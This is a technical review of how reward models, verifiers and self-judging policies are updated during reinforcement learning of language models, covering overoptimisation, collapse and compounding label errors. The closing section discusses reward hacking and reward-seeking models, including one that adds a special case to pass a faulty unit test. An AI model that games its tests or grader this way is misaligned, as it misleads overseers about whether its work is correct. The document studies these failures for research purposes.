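Restarting from the initial policy was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, partly because their outputs had lost so much variety that training had little to select from. Interpolation improved steadily, and more so with the larger reward model, but the seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

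The 2022 law assumes that training continues from the latest policy, but the gain it predicts depends on short rounds. These rounds ran far past the point where quality peaked, so their results may not count against the law. Ackermann and colleagues also continued from the latest policy, with a penalty that kept each stage closer to its starting point, and their policies kept improving. A developer who saved a policy from before the peak can reasonably continue from it. If the only saved policy has already overoptimised, starting again from the initial model is safer, although it repeats work and limits how far the policy can eventually move.

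### Adapting without new labels

Fresh labels are the expensive part of the loop, so several methods try to do without them. It helps to check where each method gets new information about the true reward.

Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. For a pair with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the weight on its loss is

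$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

In the length example, long answers are now nine times as common and short answers are a ninth as common. Each pair of long answers therefore gets a weight of 81, and each pair of short answers gets a weight of 1/81. The 100 long pairs then have a total weight of 8,100 and the 8,100 short pairs have a total weight of 100, so the reward model learns the rule that suits the current policy.

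Reweighting makes the result noisier, because it now depends mostly on 100 labels. A standard measure of effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives 152 for this dataset of 10,000 pairs. If the old policy had never written a long answer, no weighting could have helped. Reweighting gives the most relevant old labels more influence on the reward model, but it adds no new information about what people want.

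To control the noise, the researchers raised the weights to the power of 0.001 in their main experiments. At that setting, a pair that has become a million times as likely gets only about 1.4% more weight than one whose likelihood hasn't changed. Even so, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with this method beat the reference summaries of Reddit posts 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, averaged over three seeds. The ablation, which used one seed, shows where the gain came from.

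| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the critic reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, one retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two retrainings | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point of the KL penalty accounts for most of the improvement. Reweighting adds one to four points, which could be due to chance with a single seed. Updating the reward model after every 100,000 answers worked better than updating it after every 25,000 or 50,000. The researchers suspect the critic is the cause, because it starts over after each reward model update and predicts poorly until it catches up.

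Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, use unlabelled text from the new setting as well as labelled comparisons from the old one. Their method, DIAL, adds a second output layer to the reward model and trains it to give different scores to old and new text. The rest of the network trains against that layer, so that its internal descriptions of the two kinds of text become hard to tell apart, while the scoring layer learns from the old comparisons. If the reward model's score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between descriptions, the paper's bound is

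$$\text{error on new text}\ \le\ \text{error on old text}+\frac K2\,W$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. The bound can hold only if people rank similar answers alike in both settings. If changing one word makes a true answer false, $W$ can be tiny and the error still large.

DIAL raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labelled comparisons were in English and the test was in Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 84.5% to 92.0% when only ten examples had labels. Preferences plausibly carry over in those cases. None of the paper's four tests involved a policy drifting under optimisation, where DIAL could backfire. If the new policy cites invented clinical trials and the old one didn't, DIAL trains the network to ignore that difference, and the unlabelled answers contain no information about whether it makes them worse.

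Mutual-Taught (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*) retrains the reward model by assuming that the updated policy's answers are better than the earlier policy's. It first improves the policy with DPO, using the current reward model to choose between the policy's answers. It then pairs each new answer with one the earlier policy gave to the same prompt, labels the new one as better, and retrains the reward model on these pairs. To limit the damage from wrong labels, the method keeps whichever policy saved during the round most often beats the previous policy. It also discards a pair if the reward model scores the older answer higher by more than one standard deviation.

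With a retrained reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% for repeated DPO with a fixed reward model. The reward model's average on RewardBench rose from 84.7 to 87.0, with nearly all of the gain coming from reasoning questions. The retrained reward model also helped a different policy, Mistral 7B, which reached 46.8% instead of 42.0%.

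The labels are right as long as optimisation is making answers better. Once it starts making them worse, training on the labels makes the reward model favour whatever the policy has been exploiting. Neither safeguard detects this, because both use the current reward model's scores, one to select the winning policy and the other to discard pairs, so a new answer that the model overrates easily passes both. Shi and colleagues warn that unlimited iterations may cause overoptimisation. Collecting a few hundred human comparisons between the new and previous policies in each round would test whether the new policy's answers are better, as all the other labels assume.

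### Process rewards that follow the policy

If a fixed check can grade the final answer, it can label every new rollout with almost no extra work, so an evaluator can be updated throughout training. Process reward models particularly need these updates. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a process reward model trained on 10,000 rollouts kept giving an agent higher scores after the agent's success rate had begun to fall. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), policies trained only on process reward model scores ended up writing empty answers, nonsensical answers, or just a single step.

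Updating a process reward model normally requires labels for each step. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid this with a method called PRIME. It uses an idea from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024): represent the score of a whole answer as a log-ratio between two language models, and train one of them on outcomes alone. The score then divides into a reward for each token:

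$$r_\phi(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the evaluator, a language model separate from the policy, and $\sigma(r_\phi)$ is its predicted probability that the answer is correct. With $\beta=0.05$, a token gets a reward of about 0.07 if the evaluator gives it probability 0.8 and the reference model gives it 0.2.

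At each training step, PRIME samples four answers per prompt and grades them with an answer key or unit tests. It drops prompts that are too easy or too hard for the policy, computes the token rewards, and updates the evaluator on the grades. The policy then trains on the sum of two advantages, one from the token rewards and one from the grades.

Cui and colleagues initialized the evaluator as a copy of the initial policy, so every token's reward was zero at first. A version trained beforehand on 500,000 extra examples did worse, even when it also kept learning during the run. When the researchers froze that version, its accuracy on the policy's answers started high and gradually fell, while the accuracy of the updated evaluators rose. After 240 steps, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for one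 trained on the grades alone.

The experiment also compared using the evaluator as a reward with using it as a baseline. Under PPO, the average was 39.4% when the token rewards were added to the return, 36.6% when the evaluator replaced the critic, and 35.8% with an ordinary critic. PRIME's token rewards are less likely than ordinary process scores to encourage padding, because they add up to a single prediction of correctness, and the next update corrects that prediction if padded answers fail.

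PRIME gets all its new information about the true reward from the answer key. If the policy reaches right answers by invalid reasoning, the evaluator will learn to reward the tokens of that reasoning. The method therefore gives more detailed credit for what a fixed check already measures, and can't be used for a task without such a check.

### Discriminators

Some tasks have no answer key but do have good examples, such as essays by skilled writers. A discriminator is a network that estimates the probability $D(x,y)$ that an answer came from the examples and not from the policy. It trains on both kinds of answers throughout the run, and the policy's reward is $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$. If both sources supply equally many answers and the discriminator is ideal, then

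$$\log\frac{D(x,y)}{1-D(x,y)}=\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the examples. The average of this reward over the policy's own answers is minus the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $q$, so the best policy matches the examples exactly.

Suppose 80% of the reference essays cite a source and 20% of the policy's do. Based on that feature alone, an essay with a citation gets a reward of $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx+1.39$ and one without gets −1.39. If the discriminator stayed frozen, the policy would learn to cite a source every time. If the discriminator is retrained when 95% of the policy's essays have citations, an essay with one gets $\log(0.8/0.95)\approx-0.17$ and one without gets +1.39, which pushes the policy back towards 80%.

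An updated discriminator can therefore correct an exploit that nobody has labelled, provided the exploit makes the policy's answers look different from the examples. But it rewards any resemblance to the examples, even in ways that don't matter. If the human essays contain typing errors, the policy earns reward for making them too. The reward also doesn't favour an answer for being better than the examples. Once the policy matches the examples, the ideal discriminator gives every answer a score of 0.5, which makes the reward zero.

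### A proof verifier that improves with the prover

A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but a proof in ordinary mathematical prose has to be read and judged. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do this and kept retraining it as the model writing the proofs improved.

The project began with 17,503 competition problems. Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier writes an analysis of each proof and then gives a score $s'$. If the output has the right format, the verifier's reward is $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the mathematician's score.

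Because this verifier was trained only on scores, it could give the right score for invented reasons. Mathematicians therefore also graded its written analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without reducing the accuracy of the scores. Since the same model supplied both the ratings and part of the reward, some of this gain may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier overrates.

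The proof generator writes a proof and an assessment of it. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the assessment, which has to agree with the verifier and give sound reasons. If the proof is flawed and the verifier scores it 0, the generator gets 0 for calling it perfect and 0.24 for correctly explaining why it fails. It gets 1 for a correct proof with an accurate assessment.

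As the generator improved, its errors became harder for one reading to catch. The researchers first had the verifier suggest problems for mathematicians to check, then automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem several times, and the majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score given, the proof gets that score.
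4. If no reported problem survives, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to a mathematician or out of the dataset.

In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling completely, and quality checks found that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

Unlike Mutual-Taught, this procedure can produce labels that contradict the verifier's usual judgement. If one reading finds a particular flaw 20% of the time, 16 independent readings find it at least once 97% of the time. Confirming a flaw that has already been pointed out is also easier than finding it. The new information comes from extra computation, and training then teaches the verifier to find flaws in one reading that previously took many.

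Experts graded the final system's best proofs and found that it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results also depended on a large search, with 64 initial proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. They therefore show that the verifier was good enough to guide the search, but not how much the automatic labels contributed.

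### Forgetting, cycling and compounding errors

An evaluator that trains only on recent outputs can forget what it learned from earlier ones. Suppose a reward model learns in round two to penalise padding, and the policy stops padding. The round-three answers then contain almost no padding, so training on them alone does not teach the reward model to penalise it. Shi and colleagues saw a mild form of this. When they retrained the reward model only on comparisons between successive policies, its benchmark score fell slightly, and mixing in older preference data prevented the fall. They also trained each new reward model from the same base model to avoid overfitting to repeated prompts.

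Forgetting can lead to cycling, in which the policy drops one exploit for another and returns to the first once the evaluator no longer penalises it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) shows in experiments how readily a policy could do this. When the researchers stopped rewarding two of three kinds of exploit, the policy moved to the third. Training on the true reward suppressed the exploits, but they came back quickly once the faulty reward returned. A discriminator that updates too slowly can also cause cycles, because the policy overshoots in one direction and then the other. Keeping examples of every known exploit in the training data, and a separate set for testing each new reward model, makes a return to an old exploit less likely to be rewarded and easier to notice.

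Errors compound when the evaluator's own judgements become its next training labels. Suppose that on hard problems 5% of a generator's proofs are sound, 5% have a kind of flaw the verifier never finds, and 90% have flaws it does find. Automatic labelling marks the first two groups as correct, so 5% of all labels are wrong. Training the generator then removes the proofs with flaws the verifier finds. The other two groups received the same reward, so they remain equally common, and half of all labels are now wrong. The labelling procedure is no worse, but a larger share of the generator's proofs are of the kind it mislabels. A verifier trained on those labels learns to accept the flaw.

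A developer who can get only a few expert labels per round should use some of them on answers that passed every one of the evaluator's analyses. These answers can include proofs with a flaw that the evaluator misses every time, so running more analyses doesn't help. Sending unclear cases to an expert doesn't help either, because the analyses all agree that these proofs are correct.

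## When the model supplies its own reward

Errors in labels can compound even when the evaluator is a separate network. In self-rewarding training, the policy also supplies the scores it trains on. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. Developers fine-tune a language model on good answers and on written judgements of answers, so that it can both answer and judge. The model then writes several answers to each new prompt and scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the updated model writes and judges the next round.

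The loop needs prompts but no new labels, so it suits private documents and other material nobody has had time to label. It doesn't need a second network in memory, and it can run when no stronger judge exists. The judge may also improve along with the policy, whereas a frozen reward model goes out of date. In DeepSeek-V4, the policy network also grades answers against rubrics, so at least one large developer finds the arrangement practical.

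### Better answers or a more lenient judge

When one network does both jobs, its average score can rise in two ways. Write $\pi$ and $r$ for the policy and judge before an update, and $\pi'$ and $r'$ for the same network's two roles afterwards. The change in the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r']-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]=\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r'-r]$$

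The part in large brackets is the change in the answers' score under the old judge. The last term is the extra credit the new judge gives the same answers, and it is zero when the judge is frozen. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of answers before training and 90% afterwards, but a saved copy of the original judge accepts only 58% of the new answers. The answers got two percentage points worse by the original standard, and the new judge's leniency added 32 points.

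When a model scores its own answers, most training algorithms treat the score as a fixed number and don't directly optimize how the model scores in order to raise it. But the scores and the answers depend on the same parameters, so an update meant to change the answers also changes the scoring.

When Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B using its own checklist grades of its answers as the reward, the measured reward rose while its score on the rule-checked IFEval benchmark fell from 73.9 to 55.1 by step 400. They call this always-yes collapse. Once the judge passes every item, all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, so the reward no longer pushes the policy back towards better answers. A model may also be most overconfident about the kinds of answer it writes most readily, which are the ones it has to judge.

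Freezing the judge stops its scores from becoming more generous during training but doesn't make them accurate. In the earlier test with a fixed copy of the initial model as judge, the policy neither collapsed nor improved, ending at 73.83.

### Safeguards for a shared judge

The full Soft-SVeRL method lets the judge keep learning but adds four safeguards:

- **Labelled anchors.** The model also trains as a judge on a fixed set of answers for which the correct verdict on each checklist item is known.
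- **Repeated votes.** The judge gives several separately sampled verdicts on each item, and the item passes if at least 75% are yes.
- **Replayed outputs.** Recent answers with clear votes join the judge's training data. With eight votes, six or more yes votes label an item as met, three or fewer label it as unmet, and the method leaves out the rest.
- **A penalty on lenient verdicts.** When an answer fails at least one item, training lowers the probability of the yes votes it received.

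Voting removes random errors but not consistent ones. If the judge's votes are independent and each has a 30% chance of wrongly approving a bad item, the item gets at least six yes votes out of eight only about 1% of the time. If that chance is 90%, the item passes 96% of the time, and replay then trains the judge on the wrong verdict as if it were correct. Of the four safeguards, only the labelled anchors bring in outside information about such mistakes.

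The penalty also discourages some correct verdicts, because it applies to every item that got a yes vote on a failed answer, including requirements the answer actually met. This may be why a heavy penalty did worse than a light one.

| Safeguards | IFEval after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Labelled anchors, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77 |
| Labelled anchors, three votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56 |
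| Labelled anchors and replay, three votes | 76.27 |
| Labelled anchors and replay, eight votes | 77.02 |

The best result is 3.1 points above the starting score of 73.89. Adjacent rows differ by less than a point on a test of 541 prompts, so their order could be partly due to chance. Training with an external judge, GPT-OSS-20B, had raised the same model's score to 82.41, though after 200 training steps. All four variants used labelled examples, so the results don't show that self-verification can work without labels.

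### What a frozen judge prevents

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how much the feedback loop itself worsens errors. Their main diagnostic is self-reward fidelity, the share of the current policy's answers on which the model's verdict matches that of an oracle, GPT-5. They also used GPT-5 to measure quality, defined as the share of answers that were safe.

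Three of the four models improved over three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training on safety questions. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from 89.9% to 92.2%. The fourth, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. The two Llama models had started with answers of almost equal quality, but the larger model's judgements of its own answers matched GPT-5's in 84.8% of cases, compared with 71.8% for the smaller model.

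To test whether agreement was the cause, the researchers reversed a chosen share of the 8-billion-parameter model's correct verdicts in the first round. They then continued training from the updated model in two separate runs. In one, the current model kept judging its own answers. In the other, the initial model judged the answers in every later round. The table shows the change in quality from the first round to the third, in percentage points.

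| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Judge changes with the policy | Frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | −1.6 | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| 76.3% | −7.2 | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| 72.1% | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 67.8% | −9.2 | −0.4 |
| 17.0% | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1%, the total fall over three rounds was 13.3 points, so the bad labels in the shared first update directly caused only about half a point of that. The rest came later, from a judge that the first update had altered. At 17.0%, the first update directly caused a fall of about 29.5 points, and the changing judge then caused a further fall of 48.8.

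The researchers reversed verdicts only in the first round, so from the second round onwards the frozen judge was the original one and made only its usual errors. A developer may not have that advantage. The experiment shows that freezing a fairly good judge stops one bad update from spreading, but it doesn't show that freezing a bad judge is safe.

Zhu and colleagues explain the spread through the gradients of the model's two roles, answering and judging. If $g_a$ is the gradient that trains the answers and $g_j$ is the gradient of the judge's error, a small training step of size $\eta$ on the answers changes the judge's error by about $-\eta\,g_j\cdot g_a$. Training on answers therefore also improves the judge when the two gradients point in similar directions. But if bad labels make $g_j\cdot g_a$ negative, the step increases the judge's error, and the judge then supplies worse labels for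 the next round.

Stress tests altered only the training prompts, so that the model's judgements of its own answers became less reliable. These tests greatly reduced quality, even in models that had improved on ordinary prompts. With a frozen judge, quality still fell at first, but then held steady instead of continuing to fall.

Their remedy keeps one network and filters its updates. At the start of each round, it finds the directions in parameter space that would change the model's verdicts on 16 stored answers, and during training it halves each update's movement along them. On ordinary prompts, the 3-billion-parameter model finished at 84.4% quality with the filter instead of 45.4% without it, while the three stable models finished 0.2 to 0.3 points lower. The 3-billion-parameter model had started at 88.6%, so it would still have been better not to train it.

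A judge can have a high agreement rate and still be useless. Since 89.9% of the larger model's initial answers were safe, a judge that called every answer safe would have agreed with GPT-5 more often than the real judge did, but it would have provided no training signal. So developers should also measure how many bad answers the judge accepts. The quality measure counts only safety, so it can't show whether the answers stayed useful.

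### Rewarding the majority

For questions with short answers, a model can generate its own reward without judging its answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) describes test-time reinforcement learning, which samples several answers to each problem and rewards those that match the most common one. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, the most common answer is usually right, and training makes the model give it more consistently.

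The same process reinforces a wrong majority. Suppose a policy gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the correct one 30% of the time and other answers 20% of the time. In a large group the wrong answer wins the vote and gets a reward of 1, while every other answer gets 0. With a learning rate of 1 on the answers' logits, the average update has these effects.

| Updates | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Average reward |
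|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 59% | 24% | 0.59 |
| 5 | 83% | 9% | 0.83 |

The reward rises throughout, so on this problem the training curve looks like success.

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, calculate how often such rewards are wrong. Every reward is correct if the majority answer is correct. Otherwise, the share of samples with the wrong reward is $p_m+p_t$, where $p_m$ is the majority answer's share and $p_t$ the correct answer's. In the example, this share rises from 80% at the start to 92% after five updates, so errors become more frequent as the policy becomes more confident. In controlled runs on arithmetic with the same total amount of error, they also found that rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward correct ones.

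If training only concentrates probability on the model's initial majority answer to each problem, single-answer accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy of the initial majority vote. Hwang and Hwang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the initial majority was wrong on half of them. Concentration alone could therefore raise single-answer accuracy to about 50%. Training raised it from 35.4% to 48.1% but did not improve the accuracy of the majority vote.

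A bonus for rare answers can stop the policy from collapsing onto one answer. In their version, an answer that appears $N$ times in a group of $G$ gets an extra $-c\log(N/G)$. When seven of eight samples agree, the majority answer leads by 1 from the vote, and the odd one out gets a larger bonus by $c\log 7$. The odd one therefore comes out ahead when

$$c>\frac{1}{\log(G-1)}=\frac{1}{\log 7}\approx0.51$$

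The measured threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6. It was two to four times as high when the bonus was added after GRPO divided by the standard deviation.

With $c=0.6$, at least one of 32 samples was correct on 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% without the bonus, but single-answer accuracy was only 36.5%. Hwang and Hwang prove that, for a single problem considered alone, a bonus that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities. It can keep the correct answer among the samples but can't make it more probable than a wrong answer the model already prefers. Picking out the correct answer requires other information, such as a verifier's score. Even when a process reward model chose the best of 32 samples, the untrained model was more accurate (60.3%) than the policies trained with the bonus (56.9%) or without it (52.6%).

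### What the guarantees cover

Confidence can serve as a reward in the same way as agreement. *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, by Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), analyses a loop in which the reward for an answer is its own log-probability, $r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the current policy as the reference, then gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\log\pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta}=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

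With $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. In the wrong-majority example, two rounds raise the wrong answer's probability from 50% to 66% and then 87%, and lower the correct answer's from 30% to 24% and then 11%.

The paper's main theorem bounds how often the final model gives its own most likely answer $y^*_T$ a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. After $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each, and up to constants and logarithmic factors,

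$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y^*_T\mid x)\le1-\delta\big]\lesssim\frac{S+I_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad S=c^{-1/2},\qquad I_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that any round's model gives its own top answer to any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The number $\kappa_0$ is the average of one divided by the initial model's probability for its top answer, so it is large when that probability is low.

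The theorem guarantees that the model becomes confident, whether or not it is correct. A model whose top answer is wrong satisfies the bound by becoming sure of that answer. Fu and colleagues use "poor" to mean unsure when they write that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model.

Running the loop for more rounds can also lower the bound by at most half, despite the exponential decay. Because $c$ is the minimum over all rounds, including the starting model, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. The decaying term, $I_T$, is therefore never larger than $S$, which stays the same as rounds are added.

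Confidence is still useful when the model's top answer is right. If an answer's total probability is above one half, choosing the most probable token at every step always produces it. Below one half, a likely first token can lead to a less probable answer. Self-rewarding can therefore make a model reliably produce the answer it already ranks first.

### Gains in accuracy and losses in variety

Tan and colleagues compared several of these rewards by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics problems. The table gives averages over six benchmarks.

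| Source of the reward | Accuracy of one answer | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The policy's own verdicts | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Share of samples with the same answer | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| The policy's confidence | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Pooled votes of two policies | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Training on the policy's own verdicts halved its accuracy, while training on majority votes or confidence raised it by seven or eight points. All the label-free rewards in the table reduced the chance that at least one of eight answers was correct, which suggests that the gains came mostly from making the policy favor answers it could already give. The main comparison has no control with random rewards, so some of the improvement could come from learning to present answers in the expected format.

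The best label-free method in the table trains two policies, each of which writes eight of the 16 answers to a prompt. The reward depends on the pooled vote. When the pooled answers disagree, the method gives each answer partial credit based on its share of the vote, instead of giving all the credit to the most common answer, and trains on fewer of the majority's rollouts. After training, it merges the two policies' parameters. In the ablations, removing the second policy hurt performance the most. Two policies can still make the same mistake, as separately trained reward models do.

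Lost variety also weakens the original loop with preference pairs. Wang and colleagues found that as self-rewarding training of Llama-3.1-8B went on, its chosen and rejected answers became more alike, and the gap between their scores from GPT-4o-mini shrank by a factor of nine. The gradient of the DPO loss contains the difference

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)$$

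which approaches zero as the two answers become the same. Training then has little to learn from, even if the judge is right about which answer is better.

One way to restore the contrast between chosen and rejected answers is to take the rejected answer from the initial model whenever that model's worst answer scores lower than the current model's worst. A temporary copy of the model is then trained on these pairs, and its best answer becomes the chosen one if it scores higher than the current model's best. After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B won 29.44% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.69% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, which used similar computation. The method does not correct the judge, since the current model still assigns every score.

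### Training a solver and a verifier together

One network can both generate and judge outputs without setting its own reward. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs and to judge pairs of them. The reward for both roles was based on whether the programs passed test cases, but two kinds of collapse were still possible.

The researchers call one of them the safe bet. The verifier gives each program a score $v$ between 0 and 1, and $y$ is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. With a reward of $1-|v-y|$, a score of 0.5 earns 0.5 every time, so the verifier can avoid large errors by giving every program the same score. The method therefore pays nothing unless the score is within 0.2 of the truth:

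$$r_{\text{verifier}}=\frac12\sum_{i\in\{A,B\}}\mathbf 1\big[|v_i-y_i|\le0.2\big]\,\big(1-|v_i-y_i|\big)$$

Suppose the verifier's best guess about a program is right 60% of the time. If it gives a score of 0 or 1 to match that guess, it earns 0.6 on average under either rule, but a score of 0.5 now earns nothing. A score of 0.6 also earns nothing, so the verifier can't report its uncertainty without losing the reward. A reward based on squared error, such as GenAC's, would encourage it to report honest probabilities.

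In the other collapse, the solver learns to write empty programs. If verification training includes pairs in which both programs fail, the shared model earns verification reward by writing more empty programs, because they are the easiest to judge. Singh and colleagues prevent this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program.

With these rules, joint training raised single-attempt accuracy by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests, compared with a model trained only to write programs. Both models had eight rollouts per problem, which the joint model split equally between writing and judging. Verification training also worked better on the current policy's programs than on programs collected in advance. Because both roles had an outside check, the gain supports sharing a network between them, but not letting the network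 decide what counts as correct.

### When self-rewarding works

Whether the loop helps depends first on how well the model can rank its own current answers to the prompts it trains on. For majority votes, this can be measured by subtracting the average accuracy of a single answer from the accuracy of the vote. If a policy is right 55% of the time and its majority answer is right on 70% of problems, training on the vote can raise accuracy by up to 15 points. If both figures are 55%, training will mostly make the policy more certain. For written verdicts, Zhu and colleagues found that improvement turned to decline at about 72% to 81% agreement in one model on one task. The range varied with the model, so it isn't a safe general threshold.

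Training also needs a way to correct the model's errors. Majority votes and confidence rewards don't provide one, because a more confident mistake earns a higher reward. A separately trained evaluator can retain knowledge that an update to the policy would erase, and a frozen copy of the initial model does this with almost no extra training. However, the copy must already be a reasonable judge, and it gradually becomes less suited to judging the policy's new answers. Correct labels or test results are a stronger safeguard because they can reveal mistakes by both the policy and the judge.

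A developer can check both conditions in each round by having the current judge and a saved copy of the initial one score a few hundred labelled answers from the current policy, including plenty of wrong ones. Suppose the current judge goes from accepting 30% of wrong answers to accepting 55%, while the saved copy still accepts 30%. The current judge has become more lenient, and the developer should return to an earlier checkpoint and train with the saved judge. If both judges accept 55%, the wrong answers have become more convincing, and freezing the judge won't help. The developer then needs new labels or a better evaluator before another round.

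## What the trained model learns about its grader

The scores in reinforcement learning determine which outputs a model becomes more likely to produce, but not why it produces them. The model can learn a habit that happened to score well, the goal its designers intended, or a disposition to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. Researchers call the last of these reward-seeking. The grader can be any process that scores or checks the model's outputs, such as a reward model, a set of unit tests or a monitor that watches a released model. Saying that a model believes something about its grader means only that it contains information about the grader and acts on it.

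### Why the explanations are hard to tell apart

Suppose unit tests supply the reward for a coding model, and its programs pass them. The model may be repeating routines that usually pass, trying to write the program the user wants, or working out what the tests check and writing code to satisfy those checks. On a well-made task, all three lead to the same program and the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour any of them.

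A faulty test can distinguish a model that seeks reward from one that repeats its routines or one that wants to help the user. If the test expects the wrong output for one input, the model that repeats its routines will write its usual program and fail. The model that wants to help will also fail, but will report the mistake. The reward-seeker will add a special case for that input and pass. Developers could reward models for reporting faulty tests, but a reward-seeker that expected this would report them too.

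Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking. A model can skip hard tests out of habit without any information about how its work is scored, and a reward-seeker with an accurate grader may behave well.

### Whether reward becomes a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that policy-gradient training won't normally produce a model whose main goal is reward. Reward strengthens the computations that led to a rewarded action, and those computations need not involve any thought of reward. In one of Turner's examples, a trainer presses a button whenever an AI system puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the system's tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the system later learns what the button does, it will use its existing preferences to decide whether to press it. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish, so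 a system that cares about clearing rubbish has a reason to leave the button alone.

Turner disputes the objection that training, because it selects for high reward, should eventually produce a model that wants reward. He argues that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals whose goal is genetic fitness. Training that selects for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours a model that seeks red objects just as strongly as one that seeks reward.

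The best argument for the opposing view begins with the breadth of modern training. A language model may train on programs, proofs and essays, which have different standards of success. Working out what the grader rewards helps with all of them, so every kind of task can strengthen the model's tendency to do it. Turner accepts that a broad curriculum might have this effect. A language model has also read about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, whereas the system in Turner's example learned about the button after its preferences had formed. Turner notes that pretraining changes the starting point in ways the essay does not analyse.

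Mistakes by the grader strengthen the case that training favors a model that predicts the grader over one that gives the intended answer. Suppose a grader gives the intended answer a score of 1 on 95 tasks out of 100, but on the other five gives it 0 and gives a wrong answer 1. A model that always gives the intended answer averages 0.95, while one that predicts the grader perfectly averages 1. A learned evaluator's consistent errors give this kind of advantage to a model that can predict them.

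The training algorithm also doesn't determine whether the trained model aims for reward. The forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites an argument by the writer Gwern that reward is the goal for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Even a simple update rule can train a network that plans ahead internally, and it might plan for reward or for something else.

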